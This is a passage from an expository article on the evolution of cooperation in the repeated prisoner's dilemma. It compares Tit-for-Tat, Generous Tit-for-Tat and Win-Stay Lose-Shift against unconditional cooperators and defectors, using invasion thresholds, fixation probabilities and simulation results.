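$$\pi_{TFT}=(b-c)x-c(1-\delta)(1-x),\qquad \pi_{ALLD}=b(1-\delta)x$$

Setting the two payoffs equal and solving for x gives the share above which TFT grows:

$$x^*=\frac{c(1-\delta)}{\delta(b-c)}$$

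In the running example with δ = 0.9, this is 5.6 per cent. It falls quickly as games get longer, to 2.6 per cent at δ = 0.95 and 0.5 per cent at δ = 0.99, because a TFT player loses to a defector only in the first round but gains from meeting another TFT player in every round.

A rare TFT mutant starts below any such threshold. One way it can still spread is for TFT players to meet each other more often than they would by chance, for example because they live close together. If a TFT player plays a fraction r of its games with other TFT players and the rest with defectors, it earns 2r − 0.1(1 − r) in the running example. The defectors, who almost never meet a TFT player, earn about 0. TFT earns more once r exceeds 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. The cluster can be a tiny part of the population as long as its members play about one game in twenty with each other.

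The other way TFT can become common enough to spread is by luck. In a population of 100, TFT players earn more than defectors once there are seven of them. If payoffs had no influence, the descendants of one mutant would have a one in seven chance of ever reaching that number. In a population of 1,000, they would need to reach 57, and the chance would be one in 57. Selection against TFT below these numbers makes both chances somewhat smaller.

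### The one-third rule

Luck of this kind helps any mutant, so a fair comparison for TFT is a neutral mutant, whose fixation probability is 1/N. Nowak and colleagues found that if selection is weak and the population is large, TFT replaces ALLD with a probability above 1/N whenever x* is below one third.

The one third comes from how the number of mutants changes by chance. Under weak selection, this number follows something close to a random walk that starts at one and stops at zero or N. Most walks end early, so low numbers are visited more often than high ones. In a large population, the expected number of visits to a mutant share x is proportional to 1 − x, and the average of x with these weights is 1/3. TFT's payoff advantage over ALLD rises linearly with x, so its average over the walk equals its value at x = 1/3. If TFT has the higher payoff at that point, selection on balance favors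 it.

In the donation game, x* < 1/3 means

$$\delta>\frac{3c}{b+2c}$$

which is 0.6 in the running example, or an average of 2.5 rounds. This is stricter than the conditions for TFT to be a Nash equilibrium against itself (δ above one third) and for it to be risk-dominant (δ above one half). Even so, it doesn't ask for very long relationships.

Small populations need longer games. For general payoffs and an average of n rounds, Nowak and colleagues give the condition

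$$n(R-P)(N-2)>T(N+1)-S(2N-1)+P(N-2)$$

With Axelrod's payoffs, the game must last more than 10.5 rounds if N = 3, 6.75 if N = 4 and 3 if N is large. With two players the condition never holds, because a TFT player who helps the only competitor falls behind.

Very large populations also make it hard for TFT to invade, unless selection is extremely weak. The number of TFT players needed to pass the threshold grows with N, and selection works against TFT until it reaches that number. Nowak and colleagues therefore conclude that cooperation starts most easily in populations of intermediate size. In the running example, under pairwise comparison with β = 1, a TFT mutant among defectors is twice as likely as a neutral mutant to take over a population of 10, and 4.7 times as likely in a population of 100. In a population of 1,000 its chances are about the same as a neutral mutant's, and in one of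 10,000 it has practically none.

The advantage can also be small. Baek and colleagues report that TFT has a fixation probability of 0.013 among 100 defectors in an infinitely repeated game with a 1 per cent error rate, compared with 0.01 for a neutral mutant. But defectors never adapt to keep TFT out, and new TFT mutants keep arising, so one eventually takes over.

### Losing ground to unconditional cooperators

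Once TFT has taken over, ALLC can spread by neutral drift if nobody makes mistakes. This is harmless at first. Suppose ALLC players make up a share y of the population and TFT players the rest. A rare defector earns b from an ALLC player in every round, but from a TFT player only in the first. The defector does better than the cooperators, who all earn b − c, if

$$y>1-\frac{c}{b\,\delta}$$

In the running example, that is 63 per cent. TFT players protect the ALLC players from invasion until the share of ALLC players exceeds this threshold, when defectors have enough of them to exploit and can spread.

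Errors speed up the shift from TFT to ALLC by making selection favour ALLC. With δ = 0.9 and a 1 per cent error rate, an ALLC player among TFT players earns 1.95 per round, while TFT players earn 1.83 with each other. In a population of 100 with β = 1, the probability that a single ALLC mutant takes over rises from 0.01 without errors to about 0.10 with them.

If TFT players need any effort to watch and remember what the other player did, this has a similar effect. ALLC players don't have to do this, so they then do slightly better than TFT players in a population where everyone cooperates.

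### The cycle

These steps form a loop: TFT replaces ALLD, ALLC replaces TFT, and ALLD replaces ALLC. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied it in finite populations with mutation between the three strategies. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, give the payoffs of that study. Each game lasts ten rounds without errors, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.1, and a TFT player pays a complexity cost k in each game for remembering the last move. The row player's total payoffs are then:

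| | Against ALLC | Against ALLD | Against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| ALLD | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| TFT | 30 − k | 9.1 − k | 30 − k |

ALLD is the only strict Nash equilibrium here, meaning the only strategy that scores higher against itself than any other strategy scores against it. TFT is not one because an ALLC player among TFT players scores k more than they do, and ALLC is not one because a defector among ALLC players earns 50 instead of 30. But against defectors, TFT scores only 0.9 + k less than ALLD, and it does better than ALLD overall once its share of the population exceeds (0.9 + k)/16.9, or about 8 per cent if k is 0.5.

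Imhof and colleagues found that the population cycled from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back, whereas the standard theory for infinite populations would predict defection in the long run. The population's time average could be concentrated entirely on TFT, even though TFT isn't an equilibrium of this game.

Chance carries TFT over the threshold when defectors are common, and it can also sustain a cycle that would otherwise die out. Bladon and colleagues showed that, for some settings, the equations for an infinite population with mutation describe a spiral toward a steady mix of the three strategies. In a finite population, random births and deaths keep pushing the mix away from that point, which produces a fairly regular oscillation between cooperation and defection.

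TFT can be common even though ALLC can always replace it, because a strategy's frequency depends on how long it lasts before being replaced. ALLC populations are short-lived because most defectors who appear in them succeed. The rest of the time, the population is mostly TFT if TFT loses to ALLC more slowly than ALLD loses to TFT, and mostly ALLD if the reverse is true.

The running example (δ = 0.9, β = 1, no complexity cost, all mutations equally likely) gives these shares of time in the rare-mutation limit:

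| Population size | Error rate | TFT | ALLD | ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 64% | 28% | 8% |
| 100 | 0 | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 50% | 50% | under 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 27% | 69% | 4% |

Without errors, TFT does best in the middle-sized population, where it invades defectors most easily relative to a neutral mutant. An error rate of 1 per cent turns a population that mostly plays TFT into one that mostly defects. Errors barely affect TFT's ability to invade, but they make ALLC replace it ten times as fast. This largely explains why ALLD was the most common strategy when Baek and colleagues modelled 100 players who made errors, whereas Imhof and colleagues found that TFT could be the most common.

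Another possible objection is that three strategies are too few. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) describes ALLC, TFT and ALLD as the traditional starting point, but recommends an unbiased set of strategies of equal computational complexity. Such a set would also include Anti-Tit-for-Tat, which does the opposite of the other player's last move and is as simple as TFT. Baek and colleagues included this rule and found that it adds an intermediate step, in which ALLC gives way first to Anti-Tit-for-Tat and then to ALLD. Leaving it out changes the overall dynamics only slightly. Strategies that also use the player's own last move, such as WSLS, make a much bigger difference.

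### Whether defectors can protect TFT

One reply to the argument from drift is that TFT and ALLC earn the same payoff only if nobody defects. When defectors are present, an ALLC player loses c to each of them in every round, while a TFT player loses c only in the first. If defectors make up a share z of the population, TFT earns *cδz* more per round than ALLC. A small number of defectors therefore helps TFT, because it keeps ALLC players from becoming common enough for defectors to invade.

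Mutation can supply such defectors if it is frequent enough to keep several strategies present at once. Differences in quality between individuals can too, because some animals or people are too young, sick or poor to help anyone, whatever strategy they would otherwise follow. Selection can't remove this kind of defection by removing a strategy, so every generation contains some of it.

Even a few such individuals can make ALLC much less likely to displace TFT when there are no errors. Suppose 1 per cent of the population never helps and nobody imitates them. In the running example, TFT then earns only 0.009 more per round than ALLC. In a population of 100, this advantage lowers the probability that an ALLC mutant displaces TFT from 0.010 to 0.006. In a population of 1,000, where chance has less influence, it lowers that probability from about one in a thousand to about one in a million.

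This protection depends on which mutants arise, though. In most models, including the one behind the table above, each strategy is equally likely to mutate into any other. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, dropped this assumption for reciprocal strategies and found that reasonable alternatives led to less cooperation. In the model behind the table, for example, if defectors produced TFT mutants only a tenth as often, TFT's share of the time in the error-free population of 100 would fall from 82 to 32 per cent, and ALLD's would rise to 67 per cent.

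Errors are a more serious difficulty. They cause disputes that lower TFT players' payoffs against each other, and TFT's advantage over ALLC against a few defectors is too small to make up for this loss. At δ = 0.9 and a 1 per cent error rate, TFT players earn more than a rare ALLC mutant only if defectors make up at least 12 per cent of the population. In an infinitely repeated game, where disputes between TFT players have their full effect, about half the population would have to defect.

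## Generous Tit-for-Tat: how much forgiveness is safe

A GTFT player sometimes cooperates after its opponent defects, which ends cycles of retaliation that two TFT players would continue. Defectors also benefit from this forgiveness. If the forgiveness probability q is too high, defecting against GTFT players yields a higher payoff than cooperating with them.

### The limit in the donation game

In a long donation game, an ALLD player receives b each time a GTFT player forgives and never pays a cost, so it earns qb per round. GTFT players earn b − c with each other if nobody makes mistakes. They earn more than a rare defector if qb < b − c, or

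$$q<1-\frac{c}{b}$$

In the running example, the limit is two thirds. At q = 0.8, a defector would earn 2.4 per round, while the GTFT players would earn 2.

No cleverer opponent can get around this limit. Suppose a player cooperates in a share y of all rounds against someone with the reactive strategy (p, q). The reactive player then cooperates in a share q + (p − q)y of rounds, so the opponent earns

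$$b\,[q+(p-q)y]-cy \;=\; bq+[\,b(p-q)-c\,]\,y$$

This is a straight line in y, so unless the slope is zero, the best reply is to cooperate either always or never. The order of the moves and the length of the opponent's memory make no difference. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) proves the same for every game in which a player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on their own action and another that depends on the other player's.

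In the donation game, their theorem allows only three kinds of reactive equilibrium. The first consists of cooperative strategies with p = 1 and q ≤ 1 − c/b, including TFT if it opens with C. The second consists of strategies with q = 0 and p ≤ c/b, which end in permanent defection. The third consists of strategies with p − q = c/b, for which the slope is zero.

Shorter games, errors and small populations all lower the limit somewhat. At δ = 0.9 it is 0.63, and in an infinite game with a 1 per cent error rate it is 0.66. In a population of ten without errors it is 0.57, because a lone defector also lowers the average payoff of the nine GTFT players.

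The highest safe value of q is not necessarily the best one. These are the payoffs in the running example with a 1 per cent error rate:

| q | GTFT player against GTFT | Rare defector against GTFT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (TFT) | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 1/10 | 1.83 | 0.34 | 1.49 |
| 1/3 | 1.94 | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| 1/2 | 1.96 | 1.50 | 0.46 |
| 2/3 | 1.97 | 1.99 | −0.02 |

A little forgiveness repairs most of the damage from errors, and any more mainly helps defectors. The benefit of repairing errors exceeds the help to defectors by the most when q, the probability of cooperating after the other player defects, is about 0.06.

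*Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity and requires stronger levels of forgiveness* models players whose experience with one partner can affect how they treat another. It compares the highest safe q with the q that gives the largest advantage over a defector. Without this spillover, TFT has the largest advantage. As spillover becomes more common, the highest safe q falls, while the q with the largest advantage first rises and then falls.

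### Molander's formula

The idea of a limit on generosity goes back to Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, who showed that some unconditional generosity repairs the damage errors do to TFT without inviting exploitation. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give Molander's formula for general payoffs:

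$$q_{\max}=\min\left\{1-\frac{T-R}{R-S},\ \frac{R-P}{T-P}\right\}$$

The expression on the right comes from ALLD. A defector earns T when forgiven and P otherwise, so its average payoff is qT + (1 − q)P. This is less than R only if q < (R − P)/(T − P).

The expression on the left comes from considering a player who defects every other round. This player earns T when defecting, then cooperates in the next round and earns R if forgiven and S if not. The two-round total, T + qR + (1 − q)S, must not exceed the 2R from steady cooperation. Solving for q gives the left-hand expression.

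In the donation game both expressions equal 1 − c/b. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 they differ:

$$1-\frac{5-3}{3-0}=\frac13,\qquad \frac{3-1}{5-1}=\frac12$$

The limit on q is therefore one third. Above it, a player who alternates between cooperating and defecting earns more against GTFT than the 3 per round from mutual cooperation. At q = 0.4, for example, alternating earns 3.1 per round, while ALLD earns only 2.6.

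How much forgiveness is safe depends on the payoffs. Discover's *Forgiveness Math* presents forgiving one defection in three as the best rule for an imperfect world, but that figure comes from Axelrod's payoffs. In the donation game, if b were only 1.2 times c, the safe limit would be one in six.

### How TFT made room for GTFT

Molander compared the payoffs of pairs of strategies but did not show whether a population would ever become this forgiving. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated the evolution of such a population in 1991 and published the results in 1992. They drew 99 reactive strategies at random from all combinations of p and q and added one close to TFT, (0.99, 0.01). All the strategies started with equal shares of the population, which then grew or shrank according to their payoffs in infinitely repeated games with Axelrod's payoff values.

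The success of generous strategies depended on adding TFT to the starting population. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes Nowak and Sigmund's finding that random strategies alone usually led to the ones nearest ALLD (always defect). According to *Discover*, the pair found this by accident. Nowak's home-made random number generator had produced TFT too often, and generous strategies kept winning. When he corrected it, defectors took over every time. The two then noticed that starting with about 1 per cent TFT reversed the outcome.

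With the near-TFT strategy included, defectors still did best at first because they could exploit the many unconditional cooperators. Once the cooperators had nearly disappeared, the defectors earned little from each other, and the near-TFT players spread. More generous players then displaced them, and the strategy closest to (1, 1/3) won. Sigmund's summary was that it is "good to have police but not to be police". Discover puts the two turning points at about 100 and 300 generations.

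A strict strategy had to come first because generous players do worse against defectors. Defectors earn 1 with each other. Against them, a near-TFT player earns 0.99, but a GTFT player with q = 1/3 earns 0.67. In a population that otherwise plays ALLD, near-TFT players need to make up 0.8 per cent of the population to do better than the defectors, while GTFT players need to make up a third.

After the defectors have gone, the near-TFT players earn only 2.25 against each other because of their disputes. A player with the strategy (0.99, 0.1) earns 2.81 against them. Grim notes that a TFT player who never made mistakes would have blocked this last step, since more generous players would earn no more against TFT than TFT players earn with each other.

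Grim repeated the experiment with 121 evenly spaced strategies over 12,000 generations. Near-TFT had effectively eliminated the defectors by generation 250. The population then became more forgiving in steps, with q rising from 0.01 to 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.3. Evolution stopped there, just below Molander's limit.

The simulation's equations, however, unrealistically allow a strategy's share to become arbitrarily small without reaching zero. In Grim's run, the strategy that eventually won fell to less than a trillionth of its original share before recovering. Grim estimated that a real population would need hundreds of trillions of members for that strategy to survive. In a population of ordinary size, generous players would have to reappear by mutation after TFT had removed the defectors.

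Núñez Rodríguez and Neves replaced the simulation with a proof for three strategies: near-TFT, ALLD and a generous strategy (1, q). If q is below the limit, a range of starting populations ends up with only generous players. If q is somewhat above the limit, the defectors can still die out in games like Axelrod's, but near-TFT players remain alongside the generous ones.

### Evolution by small steps

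These simulations included all the strategies from the start, whereas adaptive dynamics assumes that nearly everyone uses the same strategy and that mutants differ from it only very slightly. The population evolves in the direction that most rapidly increases a mutant's payoff against the residents. Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2024), in *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory*, credit Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund with proposing the equation for this change in 1990.

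For reactive strategies in the donation game, the direction depends on a simple comparison. One additional act of cooperation costs c and raises the other player's probability of cooperating in the next round from q to p, which is worth b(p − q). Cooperating more therefore pays if

$$p-q>\frac{c}{b}$$

Let s = q/(1 − p + q) be the residents' rate of cooperation with each other. Differentiating the mutant's payoff gives

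$$\dot p=\frac{b(p-q)-c}{1-(p-q)^2}\,s,\qquad \dot q=\frac{b(p-q)-c}{1-(p-q)^2}\,(1-s)$$

The factors s and 1 − s appear because p matters only after the other player has cooperated and q only after a defection. Both probabilities rise if p − q is greater than c/b, making players more reliable and more forgiving, and both fall if it is smaller.

Under the equations, a population stays the same distance from TFT, which is at the point (1, 0), so it moves along part of a circle. In the running example, a population that starts at (0.7, 0.2) ends at about (1, 0.36), which is a form of GTFT. One that starts at (0.4, 0.3) ends at about (0.33, 0), where nobody cooperates.

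In *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*, LaPorte and Nowak (2023) identify the attracting end points on the boundary as GTFT with q up to 1 − c/b and ALLD-like strategies with q = 0 and p up to c/b.

Without errors, selection on q stops when p reaches 1, because there are no defections to forgive. With errors, a more forgiving mutant among cooperators still earns slightly more, so q keeps rising until p − q falls to c/b, the limit of safe generosity.

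On the line p − q = c/b, the slope in the earlier payoff formula is zero, so every opponent earns bq. Against (1, 2/3) in the running example, an ALLD player, an ALLC player and one who tosses a coin all earn 2 per round. Boerlijst and colleagues described such strategies in 1997 in "Equal Pay for all Prisoners", and later authors call them equalizers. Since no mutant does better or worse than the residents, selection favors neither.

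After a small disturbance, selection returns a population to the line if its level of cooperation, s, is below one half, and drives it further away if s is above one half. GTFT at its limit is on the unstable part of the line. In the running example, a population that drifts from (1, 0.66) to (1, 0.68) has crossed the line, and small steps then take it to (0.32, 0) and complete defection.

The stable and unstable parts of the line are mirror images. Swapping C and D and reversing time turns any path of adaptive dynamics in the donation game into another valid path. Balabanova and colleagues prove that this symmetry holds for players who remember any fixed number of rounds.

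Memory-one strategies have four probabilities instead of two, and populations evolve towards a wider range of outcomes. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, followed populations from 6,561 starting points with c/b = 0.1. Of these, 28 per cent ended in full cooperation, 21 per cent in full defection and 6 per cent at equalizers. The rest reached other parts of the boundary. They also found that more strategies can maintain cooperation against slightly different mutants than against all possible mutants.

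GTFT is harder to reach if mutants can be very different from the residents. LaPorte and Nowak also modelled a population that adopts a randomly drawn reactive strategy whenever that strategy earns more against the residents than they earn with each other. One time in 10,000, the new strategy took over regardless of payoffs. GTFT was the most successful strategy only if c/b was below 0.224, which means the benefit had to be more than about four and a half times the cost. In the running example, the benefit is only three times the cost, which is too low.

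### From GTFT to unconditional cooperation

Even a population with q well below the limit can lose its protection against defectors. Without errors, all players with p = 1 earn b − c with each other, whatever their q. A population can therefore drift from GTFT to ALLC without any change in payoffs, as Tkadlec and colleagues explain. Defectors can invade long before the drift is complete. If GTFT players in the running example have q = 1/3, defectors do better than the cooperators once more than half the population plays ALLC.

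Errors also slightly favour ALLC over GTFT. With a 1 per cent error rate, GTFT players earn 1.94 with each other, while a rare ALLC player among them earns 1.96. If no defectors appear, selection increases the share of ALLC to nearly three quarters.

GTFT still resists ALLC much better than TFT does. In a population of 100 with infinitely repeated games, a 1 per cent error rate and β = 1, a single ALLC mutant takes over a TFT population with probability 0.61. The probability for a GTFT population is 0.016, not far above the 0.01 expected for a neutral mutant.

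GTFT is much worse at invading defectors, however. A TFT mutant takes over from ALLD with probability 0.067 and a GTFT mutant with probability 0.0004. In the rare-mutation limit, with all mutations equally likely, the population spends its time as follows:

| Available strategies | ALLD | TFT | GTFT (q = 1/3) | ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD, TFT, ALLC | 82% | 9% | – | 9% |
| ALLD, GTFT, ALLC | 98% | – | 2% | under 1% |
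| All four | 30% | 2% | 65% | 3% |

TFT is almost never common when all four strategies are available, but without it GTFT would be rare too. The population typically moves from ALLD to TFT, then either to GTFT or directly to ALLC, and from ALLC back to ALLD. It spends most of its time playing GTFT because ALLC takes a long time to displace it.

These percentages depend on including only one version of GTFT. When Tkadlec and colleagues allowed every reactive strategy, with b twice c and a mutation rate of one in 10,000, defecting strategies were the most common. They also proved that with only ALLD, GTFT and ALLC, a large population with rare mutations spends almost all its time at ALLD, whatever the values of c and q. More frequent mutation can prevent this, partly by supplying defectors that limit the spread of ALLC.

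## Win-Stay Lose-Shift: resisting unconditional cooperators at the price of exposure to defectors

TFT and GTFT populations become vulnerable to defectors once enough of their members switch to ALLC. WSLS players keep ALLC from spreading by exploiting ALLC players after a mistake. But they cooperate with a defector every other round, so WSLS needs a higher benefit from cooperation than TFT does.

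### A rule from learning psychology

The idea behind WSLS is older than the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Learning to Cooperate Without Awareness in Multiplayer Minimal Social Situations*, Colman, Pulford and colleagues trace it to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that animals tend to repeat responses that bring satisfaction and stop those that bring discomfort.

In 1959 Thibaut and Kelley used win-stay lose-shift to explain experiments from earlier that decade. Two people sat in separate rooms, each with one button that gave the other person points and one that gave them an electric shock. Neither knew that anyone else was involved. In later experiments without shocks, pairs still learned to reward each other, typically with about 75 per cent of their choices after 200 rounds. Two people who strictly repeated rewarded choices and changed punished ones would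 have been rewarding each other consistently by the third round, so Colman and colleagues suggest that people follow a noisy version of the rule.

These experiments show that a WSLS player only has to remember their own last move and whether the result was good. They don't have to see what the other player did, as a TFT player does.

Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah rediscovered the rule in 1965 and called it Simpleton. The mathematicians David and Vivian Kraines found it again in 1989 and named it Pavlov. Brembs (1996) objects in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* that "Skinner" would have been a better name, because Pavlov studied a different kind of conditioning.

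Kraines and Kraines used the name Pavlov for a family of strategies whose users gradually become more or less likely to cooperate as they learn from their payoffs. WSLS is the extreme case, in which one bad result is enough to change the player's move. In *Evolution of Learning among Pavlov Strategies in a Competitive Environment with Noise* (1995), they found that only mutants who learned slightly faster than the residents could invade a population of such learners. They also report that much faster learners overreacted and that WSLS often did poorly.

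### What counts as a win

A player who wants to stay after wins and shift after losses needs an aspiration level, the payoff that separates one from the other. Imhof and colleagues place it between P and R for WSLS, which in the running example means anywhere between 0 and 2. Other levels produce other memory-one strategies:

| Aspiration level | Payoffs that count as losses | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
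| Below S | none | (1, 1, 0, 0), never change |
| Between S and P | S | (1, 0, 0, 0), Grim Trigger |
| Between P and R | S, P | (1, 0, 0, 1), WSLS |
| Between R and T | S, P, R | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Above T | all four | (0, 0, 1, 1), always change |

Players with a level below P are content with mutual defection, so they never leave it. Players with a level between R and T are dissatisfied even with mutual cooperation, so two of them alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, for an average payoff of 1 in the running example. When both players have a level between P and R, only mutual cooperation satisfies them both.

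Put more simply, WSLS cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and otherwise defects. Hilbe and colleagues identify it as the only memory-one strategy that continues mutual cooperation, retaliates against defection and lets two players recover from mistakes. Among the 16 deterministic strategies, the first two requirements fix the first two entries at 1 and 0, which leaves Grim Trigger, TFT, (1, 0, 1, 1) and WSLS. Of these, only WSLS lets two players return to cooperation after a mistake. Two Grim Trigger players defect indefinitely, and two players of TFT or (1, 0, 1, 1) take turns defecting.

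### The 1993 simulations

*A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) made WSLS prominent in evolutionary theory. Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulations had included only reactive strategies, which excluded WSLS. The 1993 simulations allowed any memory-one strategy with cooperation probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so every player occasionally made an unintended move.

According to Brembs, Nowak and Sigmund ran 40 simulations, each starting with a population that cooperated at random, using the strategy (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). About once every 100 generations, they added a small number of players with a randomly drawn strategy. Each strategy's share of the population then grew or shrank according to its payoff, and any strategy whose share fell below 0.1 per cent disappeared. The runs lasted up to ten million generations, long enough for about 100,000 mutant strategies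 to appear.

More than 80 per cent of the runs ended with a strategy close to WSLS, and GTFT won in most of the others. These strategies could take a long time to win. In one run, after some early upheaval, a strategy close to ALLD dominated until a TFT-like strategy invaded around generation 92,000. GTFT replaced it, the population became more and more forgiving, and defectors returned, mostly playing something like Grim Trigger. A TFT-like strategy invaded again, but this time a relative of WSLS, (0.999, 0.001, 0.007, 0.946), replaced it and was still dominant when the run ended.

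Sun and colleagues found that remembering one's own moves doesn't always help when players make errors, although many readers took this success as evidence that it does. In their evolving populations, strategies based only on the other player's recent moves could be more robust to errors than strategies that also used the player's own moves.

### Why unconditional cooperators cannot spread

A WSLS player who accidentally defects against an ALLC player keeps defecting until the next mistake. In a long game, the ALLC player therefore averages only about (R + S)/2, however rare mistakes are.

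The table compares the three rules in the running example, for an infinite game with a 1 per cent error rate. The last column gives the probability that one ALLC mutant takes over a population of 100 at β = 1.

| Residents | Residents earn | Rare ALLC player earns | Takeover by ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 1.00 | 1.95 | 0.61 |
| GTFT, q = 1/3 | 1.94 | 1.96 | 0.016 |
| WSLS | 1.94 | 0.51 | effectively 0 |

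This protection depends on mistakes. Without them, ALLC could spread by neutral drift, as it does among TFT players. Short games also weaken the protection, because many end before the first mistake. Even so, at δ = 0.9 and a 1 per cent error rate, an ALLC player earns only 1.59 among WSLS players, who earn 1.95 with each other.

WSLS also does well in direct competition with TFT. The two earn 1.00 against each other, the same as TFT players earn among themselves, so a lone WSLS mutant is at no disadvantage. Once there are two WSLS players, they earn 1.94 from each other. In a population of 100, a single WSLS mutant replaces TFT with probability 0.07, seven times the neutral value. A rare TFT player among WSLS players earns about half as much as they do.

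GTFT is a stronger rival because, with q = 1/3, its players earn as much among themselves as WSLS players do, and each strategy resists the other when common. But disputes between the two reduce the GTFT player's payoff more, leaving it with an average of 1.73 against the WSLS player's 1.85. WSLS therefore needs to make up only about 29 per cent of a large population to displace GTFT.

### Resisting defectors

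Because a WSLS player cooperates with a defector every other round, the defector averages (T + P)/2. WSLS players earn R with each other if errors are rare, so they do better than a rare defector if

$$2R>T+P$$

In the donation game, this condition becomes 2(b − c) > b, or b > 2c. TFT players in a long game need only b > c. A WSLS player is as generous to defectors as a GTFT player with q = 1/2, since both cooperate with them half the time.

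No opponent can exploit WSLS players more effectively than ALLD does. When a WSLS player is about to cooperate, the opponent can either cooperate and earn R, after which the WSLS player cooperates again, or defect and earn T, after which the WSLS player defects. The opponent can then get the WSLS player to cooperate again only by defecting too, which earns P. Cooperating instead earns S, and the WSLS player defects again. Each T is therefore followed by at least one round that earns P or less, so no opponent can average more than the larger of R and (T + P)/2.

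The same condition keeps out other likely invaders. Baek and colleagues found that ALLD, Grim Trigger and (0, 0, 0, 1) can all invade WSLS when cooperation is too costly. The strategy (0, 0, 0, 1) has an aspiration level between R and T. Against a WSLS player, it repeats a cycle of mutual cooperation, exploitation and mutual defection, which gives the invader an average payoff of (R + T + P)/3. This exceeds R exactly when T + P exceeds 2R.

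Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 lie exactly on the boundary, since

$$2\times3=5+1$$

Without errors, a defector among WSLS players would earn 3 per round, the same as they do. With errors, the defector earns more than they do because mistakes reduce WSLS players' payoffs more than the defector's. At a 1 per cent error rate, WSLS players earn 2.95 with each other and a rare defector among them earns 2.985.

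With these payoffs, ALLD can invade WSLS, but a slightly less forgiving version, such as Brembs's example of (0.999, 0.001, 0.001, 0.995), can keep it out. The winner of the run described above, (0.999, 0.001, 0.007, 0.946), is even safer because its fourth probability, of cooperating after mutual defection, is lower. A defector earns 2.94 against this strategy, while its users earn 2.99 from each other.

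### How long the game must last

In shorter games, a WSLS player must also care enough about the next few rounds not to defect now. The usual test is whether a pair of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. This is stricter than a Nash equilibrium because it requires that neither player can gain by deviating after any history of moves, even one that only mistakes could have produced.

For two WSLS players, there are just two situations to check. If they made the same move in the last round, both should now cooperate. A player who defects instead earns T rather than R now and P rather than R in the next round, after which cooperation resumes. The gain is T − R and the later loss is R − P, discounted by the probability δ that the next round takes place. Defecting does not pay if

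$$\delta\ge\frac{T-R}{R-P}$$

If the two players made different moves, both should now defect and then return to cooperation. A player who cooperates now gets S instead of P and delays that return, so this deviation never benefits the player. Ruling out single deviations rules out all others, so the inequality is the only condition.

In the donation game, the threshold is c/(b − c), which is one half in the running example. The threshold for TFT against TFT to be a Nash equilibrium is one third. A value of δ below 1 can satisfy the inequality only if 2R > T + P, which is the condition for resisting ALLD. With Axelrod's payoffs, δ would have to be 1, so no finite game is long enough. *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games* gives the corresponding condition for the donation game as b ≥ 2c. That result is for subgame perfection and includes the boundary case b = 2c.

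TFT usually fails this test even when δ is high. Suppose one of two TFT players has just defected by mistake. Under TFT, the other must retaliate, which would earn that player 3, −1, 3, −1 and so on in the running example. Forgiving would earn 2 in every round, which is better if δ > c/b. If δ < c/b, TFT against TFT isn't a Nash equilibrium. TFT is therefore subgame perfect only when δ = c/b. Imhof and colleagues note that some economists have called WSLS "perfect TFT" for this reason.

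The same thresholds appear when players learn by trial and error instead of copying each other. Geng, Chen and colleagues (*Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, 2026) studied pairs of reinforcement learners, who estimate the long-term value of each move from their own experience. The learners could settle on WSLS if their weight on future payoffs exceeded c/(b − c), and on Grim Trigger if it exceeded c/b. TFT was not a stable outcome. Grim Trigger became unstable when players gave future payoffs a high weight and seldom experimented, while WSLS remained stable.

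### Forgiving mutual defection less often

If b is less than 2c, players can still protect themselves by cooperating less readily after mutual defection. Such a strategy has the form (1, 0, 0, x), where x = 1 is WSLS and x = 0 is Grim Trigger. Against ALLD, its user cooperates for one round, then defects for an average of 1/x rounds before trying again. The defector's average payoff is

$$\frac{xT+P}{1+x}$$

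which is less than R if

$$x<\frac{R-P}{T-R}$$

In the donation game, players who follow WSLS except that they cooperate with probability x after mutual defection can resist defectors if x is below b/c − 1. If b is 1.5 and c is 1, this limit is one half, so WSLS players cannot resist defectors because their x is 1.

Variants of WSLS that cooperate with probability x < 1 after mutual defection are less exposed to defectors but recover more slowly from mistakes. Two such players return to cooperation only if both cooperate in the same round, which happens with probability x² after each round of mutual defection. A mistake therefore leads to an average of 1/x² rounds of mutual defection, which is one round for WSLS (x = 1), about six for x = 0.4 and a hundred for x = 0.1.

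Baek and colleagues point out that this cost makes such populations unstable. When players make errors, mutants closer to WSLS can invade, and ALLD can more easily invade them in turn. To see why, suppose a rare mutant with probability y, greater than x, plays against residents with x. The mutant's disputes end sooner, which saves R − P for every round of mutual defection avoided. But the mutant also has fewer chances to earn T when a resident tries to cooperate alone. Adding these up, the mutant's advantage over a resident for each mistake is

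$$\left(\frac1x-\frac1y\right)\left(\frac{R-P}{x}-(T-R)\right)$$

The first factor is positive because y is greater than x. The second is positive when x is below (R − P)/(T − R), which is also the limit below which residents resist ALLD. So whenever the residents are strict enough to keep defectors out, selection favours less strict mutants.

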